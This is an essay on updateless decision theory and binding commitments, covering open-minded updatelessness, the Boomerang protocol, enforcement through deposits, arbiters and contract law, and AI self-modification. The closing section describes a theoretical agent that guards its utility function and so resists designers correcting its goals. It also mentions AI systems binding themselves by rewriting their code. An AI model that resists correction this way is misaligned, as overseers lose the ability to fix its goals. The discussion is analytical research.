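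She could resist his demand less destructively by agreeing to it with a probability of 74% and otherwise refusing to marry. He would then expect 0.74 × 6⅔ = 4.93, which is less than the 5 he would get by accepting her standard, so he would gain nothing by asking for more. If he insisted anyway, she would also expect 4.93, instead of the 0 she would get by refusing outright. Yudkowsky has proposed a policy of this kind for the ultimatum game. But if she had bound herself to outright refusal before hearing of this policy, she could switch to it only if her commitment allowed for revision.

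Kokotajlo argues that even clever agents who foresee such disasters might not wait. They would all benefit if everyone learned more before committing, but each benefits individually from committing sooner than the rest. He answers the objection that people rarely carry out devastating threats by saying that people can't summon lifelong resolve at will, whereas an AI system could bind itself by altering its code. He is not certain that commitment races will be a serious problem. But he reports that when he first heard of updatelessness, he resolved to be updateless from then on, and that he is now glad he had no way to bind himself.

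### Closed-minded and open-minded agents

Macé, Clifton and Kollin (2023) ask in *Open-minded updatelessness* what an updateless agent should do when she conceives of a possibility she had never considered. They call this awareness growth. A card player's awareness grows if she discovers a rule she had never heard of halfway through the game, but not if she sees her opponent's hand, because then she only learns which of several known possibilities is true.

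A *closed-minded* updateless agent sticks to her original plan as if she had discovered nothing. This makes her consistent over time, but her plan may depend on a serious oversight. The plan may also give her no guidance, for instance if it calls for a move that the new rule forbids. Macé and colleagues suggest that she could then follow the permitted policy closest to the old one, though this would raise the same problems as translating a vow.

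An *open-minded* updateless agent works out what probabilities she should have had at time 0 if she had conceived of everything she conceives of now. She then follows the policy that would have been best by those probabilities, among those consistent with her past actions. Unlike in ordinary updating, she does not use her observations to rule out the situations she turned out not to be in.

### Chicken against a predictor

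Macé and colleagues illustrate the difference with a version of Chicken in which a predictor moves first and Alice sees his move before making hers. He knows exactly how she would respond to each move, and he chooses the one that turns out best for him. Alice gets −10 if they crash, −1 if she swerves after he dares, and 0 if she dares after he swerves.

Some predictors dare no matter what Alice would do. Macé and colleagues call them crazy, although such a predictor might enjoy crashing. In more realistic bargaining, he might have committed to an idea of fairness that Alice has never come across. Let *p* be the probability that she faces one of these predictors.

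Alice has four policies, since she can dare or swerve in response to either of her opponent's moves. She never gains by swerving after he has swerved, so only two policies are worth comparing.

| Alice's policy | Against a normal predictor | Against a crazy predictor | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always dare | he swerves, and she gets 0 | he dares, and she gets −10 | −10*p* |
| Swerve if he dares | he dares, and she gets −1 | he dares, and she gets −1 | −1 |

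The two policies are equally good when −10*p* = −1, or *p* = 0.1. If *p* is 0.05, always daring is worth −0.5, so she should always dare. If *p* is 0.2, always daring is worth −2, so she should swerve when he dares.

The first of these verdicts is hard to accept. Suppose *p* is 0.05, Alice has adopted the policy of always daring, and the predictor dares. A normal predictor would have swerved, so she can be sure that she is facing a crazy one and that daring will get her −10 instead of −1. A CDT or EDT agent would swerve. An updateless agent dares and crashes, because her policy would have got her 0 instead of −1 in the other 95% of cases. Someone who pays Omega after the coin has landed tails reasons the same way.

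Suppose that when Alice becomes updateless, she has never thought of a crazy predictor. Always daring seems worth 0, so she commits to it. Then the predictor dares, which she had thought could not happen, and it occurs to her that he might be crazy. If she is closed-minded, she carries on as if *p* were 0, and crashes. If she is open-minded, she asks what value of *p* she should have started with, and swerves if the answer is more than 1/10.

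### How a predictor exploits an open mind

A normal predictor can take advantage of this. He knows that if he dares, Alice will think of crazy predictors for the first time, decide that she should have given them a probability of, say, 0.2, and swerve. So he dares, and she gets −1. If she had been closed-minded, he would have foreseen a crash and swerved, and she would have got 0.

Macé and colleagues call an agent exploitable if an adversary does best by making her aware of something and her new policy then does worse against that adversary than her old one would have. Alice is exploitable by this definition, even though she approves of her new policy, because she gets −1 against a normal predictor where her old policy would have got 0.

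But on average she gains from being open-minded. With *p* at 0.2, she is 1 worse off in the 80% of cases where the predictor is normal and 9 better off in the 20% where he is crazy, for an average gain of 0.2 × 9 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.

This is why she can't always have a policy that is both the best by the probabilities she should have had at time 0 and safe from anyone exploiting her by making her aware of something. Whenever *p* is more than 1/10, only swerving is best by those probabilities, and only daring is safe from such exploitation. The same conflict can arise wherever an adversary can tell an agent something that makes her change her plan to his benefit, if the change hurts her in the cases where he does this but is worth making on average across all cases.

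Macé and colleagues therefore define two versions of open-minded updatelessness. In the *ex-ante optimal* version, the agent always follows the policy that would have been best in advance, judged by her revised probabilities. In the *unexploitable* version, she does the same unless revising her policy would make her exploitable, in which case she keeps to a policy that was acceptable before her awareness grew. In Chicken, Alice always dares under the unexploitable version, which is worth −2 to her when *p* is 0.2.

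They prefer the ex-ante optimal version, and there is a good argument for it. If Alice had known about crazy predictors from the start, she would have chosen to swerve when dared, and the normal predictor would have dared her just as he does now. So he only deprives her of an advantage she had through ignorance.

A critic can answer that any blackmail victim could say something similar. If she had always known that she would face the threat, she might have planned to give in, but it is still bad to be someone whom others can profitably threaten. Open-mindedness may also start a new kind of race, in which agents behave strangely on purpose so that others will start to take strange agents into account. This tactic does not affect victims who had already allowed for such behaviour, and it works on others only if they conclude that they should have given that behaviour substantial weight from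 the beginning.

An open-minded agent might choose to close her mind, but Macé and colleagues think she would need at least one of three reasons. She might find it too much work to keep revising her policy. She might expect that staying open would lead her to beliefs or preferences she now rejects. Or other agents might respond better to a closed mind, perhaps because a fixed policy is easier to predict and so makes a more effective commitment.

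### Finding the missing probability

Alice's decision depends on whether *p* should have been more than 1/10, and she has no obvious way to find out. If she divides her confidence equally among all the kinds of predictor she can think of, *p* is 1/2. If she considers how evolution might have produced agents who like to crash, she could get a much lower figure.

A principle called Reverse Bayesianism offers a partial answer. Under this principle, someone whose awareness grows without new evidence should keep the ratios between the probabilities she already had. This doesn't help Alice, because she had considered only one kind of predictor and so has no ratios to keep, and because the principle doesn't determine how much probability to give a new possibility.

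Pettigrew, in *How should your beliefs change when your awareness grows?*, argues that Reverse Bayesianism is also wrong in cases where it does apply. Suppose you know nothing about Jan's politics and give a probability of 1/3 each to her being a liberal, a centrist and a conservative. You then learn that liberals divide into ordoliberals and classical liberals. You might reasonably give 1/4 to each of the four positions, because you would have done so if you had known about all four at the outset. Jan is then twice as likely to be a liberal as a conservative, though you had considered these equally likely.

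Pettigrew then takes the usual arguments for how to respond to new evidence and applies them to awareness growth. Some support no constraint, and others support constraints he finds implausibly strict. He concludes that rationality restricts our response to awareness growth much less than our response to evidence. If he is right, one reasonable person in Alice's position could settle on 0.05 and crash, while another could settle on 0.2 and swerve.

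Alice could have reserved some probability at time 0 for kinds of predictor she had not imagined. This might have made her more cautious about committing, but she would still have had to decide what to do once she had imagined a particular kind. Someone who makes an open-minded promise to another person could at least say in advance how she will set the missing probabilities. For example, she could promise to revise her policy only if it would have been wrong even at half the probability she later thinks she should have given the new possibility. In Chicken, Alice would then swerve only if she thought *p* should have been more than 0.2. This would make her harder to manipulate, but she would crash more often.

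### What a wiser earlier self would have wanted

A new decision theory differs from both a new fact about the world and a new possibility like the crazy predictor. Macé and colleagues do want agents to be able to revisit their commitments when they discover better principles for setting probabilities. A natural extension, called really open-minded updatelessness, allows every improvement that a "maximally wise" version of the agent would endorse. The agent then follows the policy that this version of her would have wanted at time 0. If wisdom includes knowing the correct decision theory, her commitment can cover theories that nobody has yet formulated.

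The agent has to specify what she means by wisdom, and her definition can lock in views she later rejects. Suppose an AI system commits to doing whatever a maximally wise version of itself would have wanted at time 0. It defines that version as one with the hypotheses, principles for setting priors and basic picture of reality that the system holds when it acts. Years later, it stops believing in Bayesian epistemology, the view that a rational agent starts with a prior and updates it on evidence, and no longer thinks in terms of priors. But its commitment still requires it to work out what follows from its principles for setting priors. The system allowed for every change in these principles except giving them up, so it has accidentally locked itself into Bayesianism.

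The formula given earlier for retrospective commitments has the same defect, because it can't accommodate a theory that doesn't calculate expected values. The hitchhiker's promise to do "what I should have bound myself today to do" avoids this, because it doesn't mention expected values or priors. Everyday words like "should" leave more room than technical ones for a change of framework, but also for argument about what she promised.

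### Which wiser self?

There may also be no fact about what a maximally wise earlier self would have wanted, because a person can be idealised in many ways and the resulting selves may want different things. Philosophers have found the same difficulty in the view that what is good for a person is whatever an idealised version of her would value.

An earlier self given all the relevant information might be so unlike the promiser that the promiser could not understand its advice or tell whether its reasoning had gone wrong. Its conclusions might also depend on the order in which it learned things. Suppose one woman reads the case for CDT first and comes to see Newcomb's problem as a trick that rewards irrational people, while another starts with the case for FDT and sees the problem as decisive against CDT. If each then reads everything the other has read and neither changes her mind, "what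 I would think with full information" does not pick out one theory.

More information also can't settle which influences count as improvements. Suppose a book contains no false statements but turns most of its readers into egoists. A person might say beforehand that the book would corrupt her, but after reading it she would say that it had helped her see the truth. A definition of her wiser self has to specify whether that self has read the book, and she can't decide this by learning more facts.

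She could choose the process of idealisation herself by listing today the kinds of reflection she trusts, but then she could never correct a mistake in that list. Letting her wiser self choose the process instead would be circular, because she needs a process to find out who her wiser self is. Requiring the wiser self to approve of the process that produced it does not help much, since someone brainwashed into a decision theory would probably approve of the brainwashing. And whatever process she picks, she can imagine a more careful one. For example, if ten copies of her were to check every step for a thousand years, she could imagine using a hundred copies instead.

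These problems are less serious if the different processes mostly agree. Perhaps every wiser self she could plausibly have become would tell her to pay the driver in the desert. She can then follow them on that question, even if they would disagree about counterfactual mugging. Where they do disagree, she will have to choose which of them to listen to, because there is no hidden answer for her to discover. She could reasonably leave those cases to a default she wrote down at time 0.

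A promiser could avoid much of the trouble by idealising her earlier self less. Like the couple under the Vow of Good Faith, she could ask what she would have wanted at time 0 if someone had told her about one specific possibility or argument. She would have to decide how much to explain, as the couple did in the dispute over the job abroad, but she would be consulting a recognisable version of herself.

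### Paying for the same coin every week

An updateless agent could reply that she has no need to revise anything. She worked out the best policy from her prior, and the policy already provides for everything she might observe. Demski (2024), in *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT*, argues against this. (UDT is updateless decision theory.)

His first example extends counterfactual mugging. A coin lands tails, Omega asks the agent for $100, and she pays. A week later, Omega makes the same request about the *same* toss, and it plans to return every week forever. If the coin had landed heads, Omega would have given her $10,000 for each week she would have paid on tails. The sums are the same each week, so if she was right to pay once, she seems right to pay every time. After 100 weeks she has paid $10,000. Before the toss, the policy of paying for those 100 weeks had an expected value of 0.5 × $1,000,000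 − 0.5 × $10,000 = $495,000.

Demski expects many people who would pay the first time to feel foolish by the hundredth week. He suggests that anyone who still feels comfortable replace the coin with a digit of pi. But some of his readers were happy to keep paying, and one pointed out that the repeated case resembles a single mugging for a larger sum.

His second example is more troubling. Suppose the agent's prior gives a 1% probability to Lizard World, whose inhabitants reward people for having a policy of *not* being updateless. If the lizards would pay $1,000,000 to anyone who would refuse Omega on Earth, then by her prior refusing is worth $10,000, while paying Omega is worth 0.99 × $4,950, or about $4,900. So she refuses Omega on Earth. She keeps refusing no matter how much evidence she collects that she is on Earth and that there are no lizards, because an updateless agent does not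 use this evidence to discount Lizard World.

An ordinary agent can also start out with strange beliefs, such as that a god will punish her for eating apples, but evidence can reduce her confidence in them. In a prior broad enough to let an agent learn about unfamiliar situations, it would be surprising if the influence of every Lizard World were exactly cancelled by an equally likely world whose inhabitants reward the opposite behaviour.

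Demski considers a condition he calls Eventual Learning, under which the agent acts on a prior that includes what she had learned up to some earlier date. This date keeps moving forward, so she eventually takes every fact into account. If she uses her beliefs from a year ago, she will pay Omega for 52 weeks and then stop. Before the toss, this policy had an expected value of 0.5 × $520,000 − 0.5 × $5,200 = $257,400, so she would still gain a good deal from being updateless for a while. Demski uses the condition to show that updatelessness can prevent learning, even though an agent has to learn what situation she is in before any decision theory can help her. He does not insist that rational agents must satisfy the condition.

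He also offers a rough argument for paying only some of the time. In his example, the agent starts with $500 and Omega will visit five times. The agent treats heads and tails as two bargaining parties, rather than averaging over them, and maximises the product of what each ends up with, as in the Nash bargaining solution.

| Number of times she pays | Final wealth if heads | Final wealth if tails | Product |
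|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $500 | $500 | 250,000 |
| 1 | $10,500 | $400 | 4,200,000 |
| 2 | $20,500 | $300 | 6,150,000 |
| 3 | $30,500 | $200 | 6,100,000 |
| 4 | $40,500 | $100 | 4,050,000 |
| 5 | $50,500 | $0 | 0 |

She should pay twice. The argument's weakness, as Demski admits, is that the agent who saw tails gets nothing from this bargain, so it is hard to see why she would agree to it except as part of a larger deal.

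### Learning which prior to trust

A defender of updatelessness will say that an agent has to trust her own prior, since it is her best description of the world. Demski replies with the example of an AI system whose designers want it to act on human beliefs but can't tell which of two priors represents those beliefs better. The system will be able to find out. Acting on the wrong prior, or even on a fifty-fifty mixture of the two, could be catastrophic, so the designers would want the system to learn which prior is right and then use it. Demski thinks people are in the same position, because we are still working out which prior we ought to have.

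One might object that an ordinary updateless system would do this anyway, because finding out and acting on the answer is itself a policy. Suppose people value either rainbows or puppies, with equal probability, and the system can discover which. Filling the world with rainbows is worth 100 if people value rainbows, filling it with puppies is worth 90 if they value puppies, and anything else is worth 0. Finding out and acting on the answer is worth 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 90 = 95, and always making rainbows is worth only 50, so the system will find out.

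The answer changes if people also care about situations that never came about. Suppose people who value rainbows care just as much about how many rainbows there would have been if people had valued puppies. Suppose people who value puppies care about puppies in the same way. Always making rainbows is now worth 0.5 × (100 + 100) = 100, while finding out what people value is still worth 95. The updateless system therefore makes rainbows even after learning that people value puppies. Such values may be rare, but a broad prior would include them.

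This is a good reason to treat standards differently from facts. An agent can stay updateless about how a coin landed while changing her mind about which probabilities, values or decision theory she should have used to choose her policy. A review posted under Demski's essay instead distinguishes physics from logic: she should keep her prior about physical events such as coin tosses but learn from experience about mathematics. She might then keep paying Omega when the problem uses a coin toss, but eventually stop paying when it uses a digit of pi.

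### Staying open is also an early choice

At some point the agent has to decide how much of her commitment to leave open to revision, using the beliefs she has by then. This leads to an objection to every kind of open-mindedness. Letting her later acts depend on what she learns allows her to respond sensibly to situations she did not foresee, but it may also allow other people to manipulate her. She can prevent this manipulation by ignoring what she learns, but then she may follow a foolish plan. Which is better depends on what she will learn and whom she will meet, so she can't know before she chooses.

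In Chicken, a driver who waits to see what her opponent does and then responds as well as she can will never crash, but an opponent who knows this will always dare. If both drivers notice this danger and believe the other will probably give way, each will decide in advance to ignore anything she learns about the other. They will then crash, even though neither made a mistake given her prior beliefs. An agent also can't avoid this problem by learning everything first and then deciding which information to use. An opponent can influence that decision if it depends on all the information, and if it doesn't, the agent has in effect ignored the information.

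One reply is that an updateless agent never has to avoid learning anything, because she will respond to what she learns only as her earlier self would have wanted. This is correct, but the objection concerns how she decides in advance what to respond to, and she may decide badly.

A better reply is that if the agent knows of a specific reason why staying open would hurt her, such as an opponent known to exploit open-minded people, she can take that into account. Open-minded updatelessness itself may then imply that she should stop revising her policy. If she knows of no such reason, it would be arbitrary to assume that openness will do more harm than good. This reply lets her act sensibly on what she knows, though it can't guarantee that two agents with different priors will avoid a crash.

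The objection has much less force for a promise between people who wish each other well. The husband in the marriage vow isn't looking to exploit his wife's openness to new ideas to make her back down, and both of them lose if the policy rests on an oversight, so they can safely stay open to almost anything. The hitchhiker has to be more guarded with a driver who may try to bargain for more money once they reach the city. She could promise to reconsider her policy if she discovers a kind of driver she had not thought of, but not because of anything this driver tells her during the ride.

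### Provisional commitments

Agents could also leave themselves a short time in which to take a commitment back. The Boomerang protocol is a set of rules for doing this. It requires a trusted system that records when each party commits and enforces the results, such as a blockchain or a powerful international body. It works as follows:

1. An agent publishes a commitment, which becomes binding only after a fixed delay.
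2. Before the delay ends, she decides whether to keep the commitment or withdraw it. She submits her decision in a scrambled form that nobody can read yet but anyone can check later.
3. Her decision may depend on what another agent decides, but only if the other agent's commitment becomes binding before hers does.
4. After her delay ends, she reveals her decision, and the system enforces it.

Anyone who learns her decision too early can cancel her commitment, so she has a reason to keep the decision secret. Without this rule, she could announce that she will never back down, which would make the delay useless.

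Suppose Alice and Bob are playing Chicken with a delay of one minute, and they would crash in three minutes. A crash is worth −100 to each. Daring while the other swerves is worth 10, and swerving is worth −20. One second after the start, Alice commits to daring. A second later, Bob, who has not seen this, also commits to daring. With ordinary commitments, they would now be certain to crash. Under the protocol, both can see that Alice was first. Bob submits the decision "If Alice keeps her commitment, I withdraw mine", which the rules allow because his commitment becomes binding after hers. Alice submits "I keep mine". When they reveal their decisions, the system cancels Bob's commitment, and he swerves.

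If Alice withdraws with probability *r*, deciding to dare unconditionally is worth 10*r* − 100(1 − *r*) to Bob, while his conditional decision is worth 10*r* − 20(1 − *r*). The conditional decision is better unless Alice is certain to withdraw. Bob would have reason to dare unconditionally only if he could frighten her into withdrawing or wanted a reputation for ruthlessness in later games.

A further rule lets them improve on this outcome. During the delay, Bob realises that they could both stop, and that he could then pay Alice 1 and announce that she is the braver driver. This would be worth 11 to her instead of 10, and −1 to him instead of −20. He commits to doing so if she withdraws. She will withdraw only if she can be sure he will keep his word. The third rule would not let her decision depend on his new commitment, because it becomes binding after hers, but the further rule allows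 this if Bob consents. Alice can turn the offer down, in which case he may have to make a better one, and they could run out of time while they bargain.

Under the protocol, the first agent to commit still has the advantage, so everyone will hurry to publish something at the start. The rules are meant to confine the race to that moment, but new races can easily begin elsewhere. If Alice submits her sealed decision immediately, Bob may guess that she intends to keep her commitment, so agents would race to seal their decisions unless the rules made them wait. Alice could also announce her decision and hire a reliable agent to submit it for her, making it credible before the delay ends. Or she could secretly bind herself outside the system, for example by throwing away her steering wheel. Each loophole requires another rule, and the last can be closed only if agents find it much harder to bind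 themselves outside the system than within it.

An engagement gives a couple a similar delay. After they announce that they intend to marry, other people can object and either of them can still withdraw. The couple also have time to discover that they mean different things by a fair division, which the two AI systems in Kokotajlo's example did not discover. But a delay helps only with problems that are found before it ends. It might have to last ten years to catch a change of decision theory, and the driver in the desert won't wait that long for the hitchhiker's promise to become binding.

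## Making the commitment hold

The Boomerang protocol relies on a trusted system that can enforce whatever the parties decide. Most people making a promise have to rely on something weaker, such as a deposit, a friend who agrees to settle disputes, or a reputation they don't want to lose. An agent that can edit its own code might also commit itself by changing how it makes decisions. All of these methods are easier to use when the promise names an act. If the promise refers to a later decision theory, someone has to work out what that theory requires before anyone can tell whether the promise has been broken.

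### How large a penalty has to be

Suppose the hitchhiker left a deposit with a friend before her journey and has become a CDT agent by the time she reaches the cash machine. If she is certain to lose the deposit unless she pays the driver, she will pay as long as the deposit exceeds the $1,000 she would keep by not paying.

But the friend may make mistakes. Let d be the probability that he finds a breach if she keeps the money, and f the probability that he finds one if she pays. With a deposit of F, keeping the money costs her d × F on average, while paying costs her $1,000 + f × F. She therefore pays only if

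(d − f) × F > $1,000.

| d | f | Deposit must exceed | Average loss of deposit for someone who pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | $1,000 | $0 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | $1,250 | $125 |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | $5,000 | $2,000 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | no deposit is large enough | half of any deposit |

If she promised to pay $1,000, the friend can ask the driver whether he got it, so d is close to 1 and f is close to 0. If she promised to do whatever the theory she now holds implies she should have bound herself to do, the friend has to know that theory and reason from it correctly. If he can only guess, d equals f and no deposit will influence her.

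How large the deposit must be also depends on which theory she later holds. If the friend never accuses her falsely but misses one breach in ten, an expected utility maximiser pays when the deposit is more than $1,111. If she has instead adopted the risk-loving version of Buchak's theory, with an exponent of 0.5, she gives the 10% chance of escaping a weight of about 0.32, so the deposit must exceed about $1,462. Someone who can't predict her later theory should choose a deposit large enough for the most reckless theory she might plausibly adopt.

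Attaching the penalty to something anyone can recognise is safer. Rasmusen and Stake (1998), in *Lifting the Veil of Ignorance*, imagine a couple who agree that if either is unfaithful, that spouse will pay half of the previous year's taxable income to the other. They argue that infidelity is no harder to prove than many events in commercial contracts, and that the tax return settles the amount. They contrast this with a real case in which a couple had agreed to have sex about once a week and the husband complained that his wife wanted it three times a day. Courts may reasonably refuse to enforce terms that are so hard to check.

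Penalizing a visible event may be a poor substitute for penalizing the breach itself, though. In Kosoy's marriage vow, other people can see a divorce but not whether the vow permitted it. With her second set of payoffs, the vow requires the couple to stay married, but the unhappy spouse gains ½ by leaving. A fine of 0.6 for divorcing would make that spouse stay. With the first set, the vow requires the couple to divorce, and the unhappy spouse would lose 1 by staying. That spouse would still leave, but would pay 0.6 for keeping the vow. A fine of more than 1 would prevent the required divorce.

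It also matters who gets the money. A judgment included in Verkerke's *Collaborative Teaching Materials for Contracts* describes a Kentucky case, Talbott v. Stemmons, in which a woman promised her step-grandson $500 if he gave up tobacco for the rest of her life. If he broke his pledge, he was to refund double the amount to his mother, so she stood to gain $1,000 from a single cigar. Her stake does little harm when the breach is as plain as smoking, but it would make her a bad judge of whether he had sincerely changed his decision theory.

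### Arbiters and reputation

The parties can name an arbiter to decide what an open promise requires, but they then need to decide what happens if he dies or refuses. Hawaii State Legislature's *Comments to Official Text* reproduces the official comments on part of the Uniform Commercial Code, a statute on the sale of goods that nearly every American state has enacted. The comments contrast an expert who grades cotton with a trusted expert who values a painting that has no market standard. The parties probably meant the contract to stand without the cotton expert, because someone else can do the grading, but they may not have wanted a contract without the art expert.

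Most competent decision theorists would agree on what CDT recommends in a well-described problem, so any of them could work it out. Finding the closest analogue of a marriage vow under a new theory depends more on who is judging. A couple might trust only one friend to do it, and they should write down whether the vow continues if he is unavailable. Kosoy's interpretation clause tells an arbiter to decide what the couple would have agreed on at the wedding, but it doesn't name an arbiter.

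The arbiter may also change his decision theory. If he applies his new theory, the promiser is bound by his future opinions instead of her own. The parties can prevent this by instructing him to apply her theory, but then he has to find out what it is.

Reputation works without an arbiter if other people hear what the promiser did and she still wants something from them. Suppose the hitchhiker expects to need ten more favours, each worth $300 to her, and thinks that cheating this driver would lose her half of them. She would lose $1,500 worth of favours to save $1,000, so she pays even as a CDT agent. If this is the last favour she will need, her reputation gives her no reason to pay.

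When a promise leaves open what it requires, reputation may reward the wrong act. A woman who made a retrospective commitment would rightly offer no money to the driver who would find it insulting. People who heard only that she got a lift and didn't pay might think she had cheated him. If she cares what they think, she has a reason to do whatever *looks* like keeping her word. But people can also notice a pattern that no arbiter could prove in a single case. If someone changes her decision theory five times and saves money each time, people will stop accepting promises that depend on which theory she holds.

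### Judging which theory someone holds

The couple discussed earlier promised each other to take only sensible risks with their savings. The husband now wants to take the coin toss that their shared caution rules out, and he tells his wife that he has become an expected utility maximiser. He may be sincere, but he would also have good reason to say this if he simply wanted to gamble.

Suppose that one in five husbands who want to make such a bet have really changed their theory. All of those who have changed say so, and so do half of the others. Only a third of the husbands who claim to have changed are sincere, since 0.2 ÷ (0.2 + 0.4) = 1/3. A husband's earlier behaviour would be better evidence. If 60% of the sincere ones had already applied the new theory in decisions where doing so left them worse off, and only 5% of the pretenders had, then 86% of the husbands who claim to have changed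 and have such a record are sincere.

The couple could therefore agree that a new theory counts only if the spouse who adopts it announces it before the situation arises. Since neither would know yet whom the change would favour, they would have less reason to lie about it, though a spouse who foresaw the situation could still prepare a lie.

Past behaviour is more informative about some theories than others. A person's attitude to risk affects which insurance she buys, but CDT, EDT and FDT give the same advice in most ordinary decisions. A professed CDT agent who tips in restaurants she will never revisit may be updateless in practice or may just be kind, and she may not know which.

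Even if everyone knows her theory, an outsider has to work out what it implies. Under the retrospective wording, he needs the probabilities and values she had at time 0, which may be impossible to recover unless she wrote them down. If she now accepts FDT, he also has to judge which predictions depended on her decision procedure, and experts could disagree about whether a friend's prediction did if it was based on her general character. At time 0, she can help him by writing out several cases with the answers she intends, so that he can reason from them as a judge reasons from precedents.

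### What contract law allows to stay open

American courts have long dealt with promises that the parties left incomplete. Many of the rules for them appear in the Uniform Commercial Code or in the Restatement (Second) of Contracts, a summary of the common law that judges often follow.

A promise is *illusory* if it does not limit what the promiser may do, as when someone promises to sell a car "if I feel like it". Section 77 of the Restatement deals with promises that leave the promiser a choice. According to *Offers And Agreements Where The Promisor Retains An Option*, part of an older treatise on Chest of Books, such a promise is illusory only if the choice is unlimited. For example, a promise to sell ten acres out of a particular eighty is definite enough if the ten must be of average value and quality.

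By this standard, the promise "I will do whatever I then think is rational" is not quite illusory, because it forbids the promiser from doing what she honestly considers irrational. But if nobody else can tell what that is, the limit has little practical effect.

If the promiser may choose between two performances and provides neither, the treatise bases damages on the less valuable one. Suppose the hitchhiker promised to follow whichever of two theories she liked, and one required her to pay $1,000 while the other required nothing. The driver could then claim nothing. According to Chest of Books' *Offers And Agreements In Which The Promisee Is Given An Option*, a promise is not illusory if the *other* party has the choice. Each spouse could therefore let the other decide how to translate the vow. That would make the vow's content definite, but would be reckless without a great deal of trust.

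Under section 33 of the Restatement (reproduced in Davis 2017, *Contracts in United States Common Law*), the terms of a contract are reasonably certain if they provide a basis for identifying a breach and choosing a remedy. Most of the hitchhiker's longer promise might fail this test, because it depends on which theories she uses and takes seriously. Its last sentence, "If those theories give different answers, I will pay", is more certain. Once it is clear that the theories disagree, a court can find out whether the driver received $1,000 and award him $1,000 if he did not. A fixed default therefore covers gaps in her theory and gives other people something they can enforce.

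The law on open prices is the closest parallel to a deferring or translated commitment. Under section 2-305 of the Uniform Commercial Code, as given in the New York State Senate's *Open Price Term*, a buyer and seller can make a binding contract before they settle the price. If they later fail to agree, the buyer owes the price that is reasonable at the time of delivery. If they left the price to one of them, that party must set it in good faith. If one party's fault prevents the price from being set, the other may cancel the contract or set a reasonable price. But there is no contract if they intended not to be bound until they had a price.

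Under the official comments, a seller with the power to fix the price may not charge whatever he likes. If he is a merchant, he must observe reasonable commercial standards of fair dealing, and charging his posted price normally satisfies them. A posted price is good evidence of fair dealing because other customers see it too. The nearest equivalent for a promiser is to use the same theory in her other decisions, including those where it costs her money.

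### Where the comparison fails

A court can check a price against what other sellers charge, but it has no comparable benchmark for decision theories. It can't settle a dispute between a CDT agent and an EDT agent by asking what a reasonable person would do in Newcomb's problem, because the agents disagree about which choice is reasonable. The parties could choose a standard in advance, such as the majority view of a panel of decision theorists, but they would then be promising to follow the panel.

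Courts also normally require an exchange. In Hamer v. Sidway, one of Verkerke's main cases, an uncle promised his nephew $5,000 if he gave up drinking, tobacco, swearing and playing cards or billiards for money until he was twenty-one. The New York Court of Appeals enforced the promise because the nephew had given up something he had a legal right to do. The hitchhiker's promise also involves an exchange, since the driver gives her a lift in return. A person who privately resolves to be updateless has exchanged nothing, so she cannot rely on contract law to hold her to that resolution.

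Rasmusen and Stake point out that courts commonly enforce employment contracts, even though these are often as vague as marriage contracts. But when they wrote in 1998, courts did not enforce most agreements about how spouses should behave during marriage.

Common-law courts are also generally unwilling to enforce a sum that punishes a breach instead of estimating the loss it causes. They might not enforce the forfeiture of a $5,000 deposit that secures a $1,000 debt. Describing the deal as a free choice between paying $1,000 and forfeiting $5,000 would probably not help the hitchhiker much. Chest of Books' *Negative Agreements* explains that if the purpose of such a contract is to compel one of the alternatives, that alternative is the real obligation. This limit on deposits is a problem for open promises, because the deposit has to be larger when a breach is harder to recognise.

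### Altering one's own decision procedure

An agent that could rewrite itself might not need a court or a deposit to make its commitment hold. It would need a reason to rewrite itself, and its later self would have to have no reason to undo the change.

*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) describes a chess-playing AI agent that discovers a command for changing its own utility function, which it could use to give itself the highest possible score whatever happens on the board. If the agent judges the future by whatever utility function it will have then, it uses the command. If it ignores how such changes affect its later acts, it is indifferent to making them and might damage itself by accident. If it foresees the effects and judges them by its *present* utility function, it keeps that function, because it would stop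 trying to win after the change.

Everitt and colleagues prove that an agent that reasons in this last way and starts with an optimal policy makes only harmless changes to itself. But it will also resist designers who want to correct a mistake in its goals. The result covers changes to policy and goals but not to decision theory, so it doesn't rule out a CDT agent replacing CDT before someone predicts its choices.

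In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) ask which decision procedures an agent would choose to keep. They say that a procedure *tiles* if an agent that follows it has no motive to change it. CDT does not tile in Newcomb's problem. They study two versions of Dai's updateless theory. In the *policy version*, an agent chooses its whole policy at once, as in McAllister's formula. In the *act version*, it chooses only its present act, judging that act by its prior and treating its acts in other situations as uncertain.

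The two versions can give different answers. Suppose an agent presses a red or a green button, forgets which, and then has to press one again, knowing that this is the second time. It gets $10 for pressing green twice, $5 for pressing red twice, and nothing otherwise. Under the policy version, it presses green twice. Under the act version, if its prior gives an 80% chance that the other press is red, it values red at 0.8 × $5 = $4 and green at 0.2 × $10 = $2, so it presses red.

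For the policy version, Demski and colleagues need only assume that the world is fair, meaning that an agent's success depends on its outward behaviour and not on how it reaches its decisions. Suppose the agent considers rewiring itself to refuse blackmail. It could instead pretend to rewire itself and refuse anyway. By the fairness assumption it would do just as well, so it never strictly prefers to modify itself. Demski and colleagues find this result unsatisfying because the agent settles everything in one calculation, and so never has to trust a later self whose choices it can't predict.

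Their main theorem is for the act version. It requires these assumptions:

- Each self-modification changes what the agent does in exactly one other situation, and can't force further modifications.
- Modifying itself to perform an act in that situation is worth exactly as much to the agent as pretending to do so and then performing the act anyway.
- The agent knows that it follows the act version's rule, though it may not know which acts the rule will select.
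- It is certain that the best act in the other situation, considered alone, is also the best in combination with the best unmodified act it could perform now.
- It expects to do at least as well by leaving the other act to a calculation of what is best as by naming the best act itself.

Under these assumptions, the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself, because forcing itself to perform a particular act later would be no better than letting its rule select the best act at the time.

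Demski and colleagues describe their results as mathematical sketches and call the restrictions on self-modification severe. Their model also assumes that modifications always work. They compare this assumption to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know which move it is. The proof relies on the agent's reasoning about its own probabilities, which is difficult to do without contradiction.

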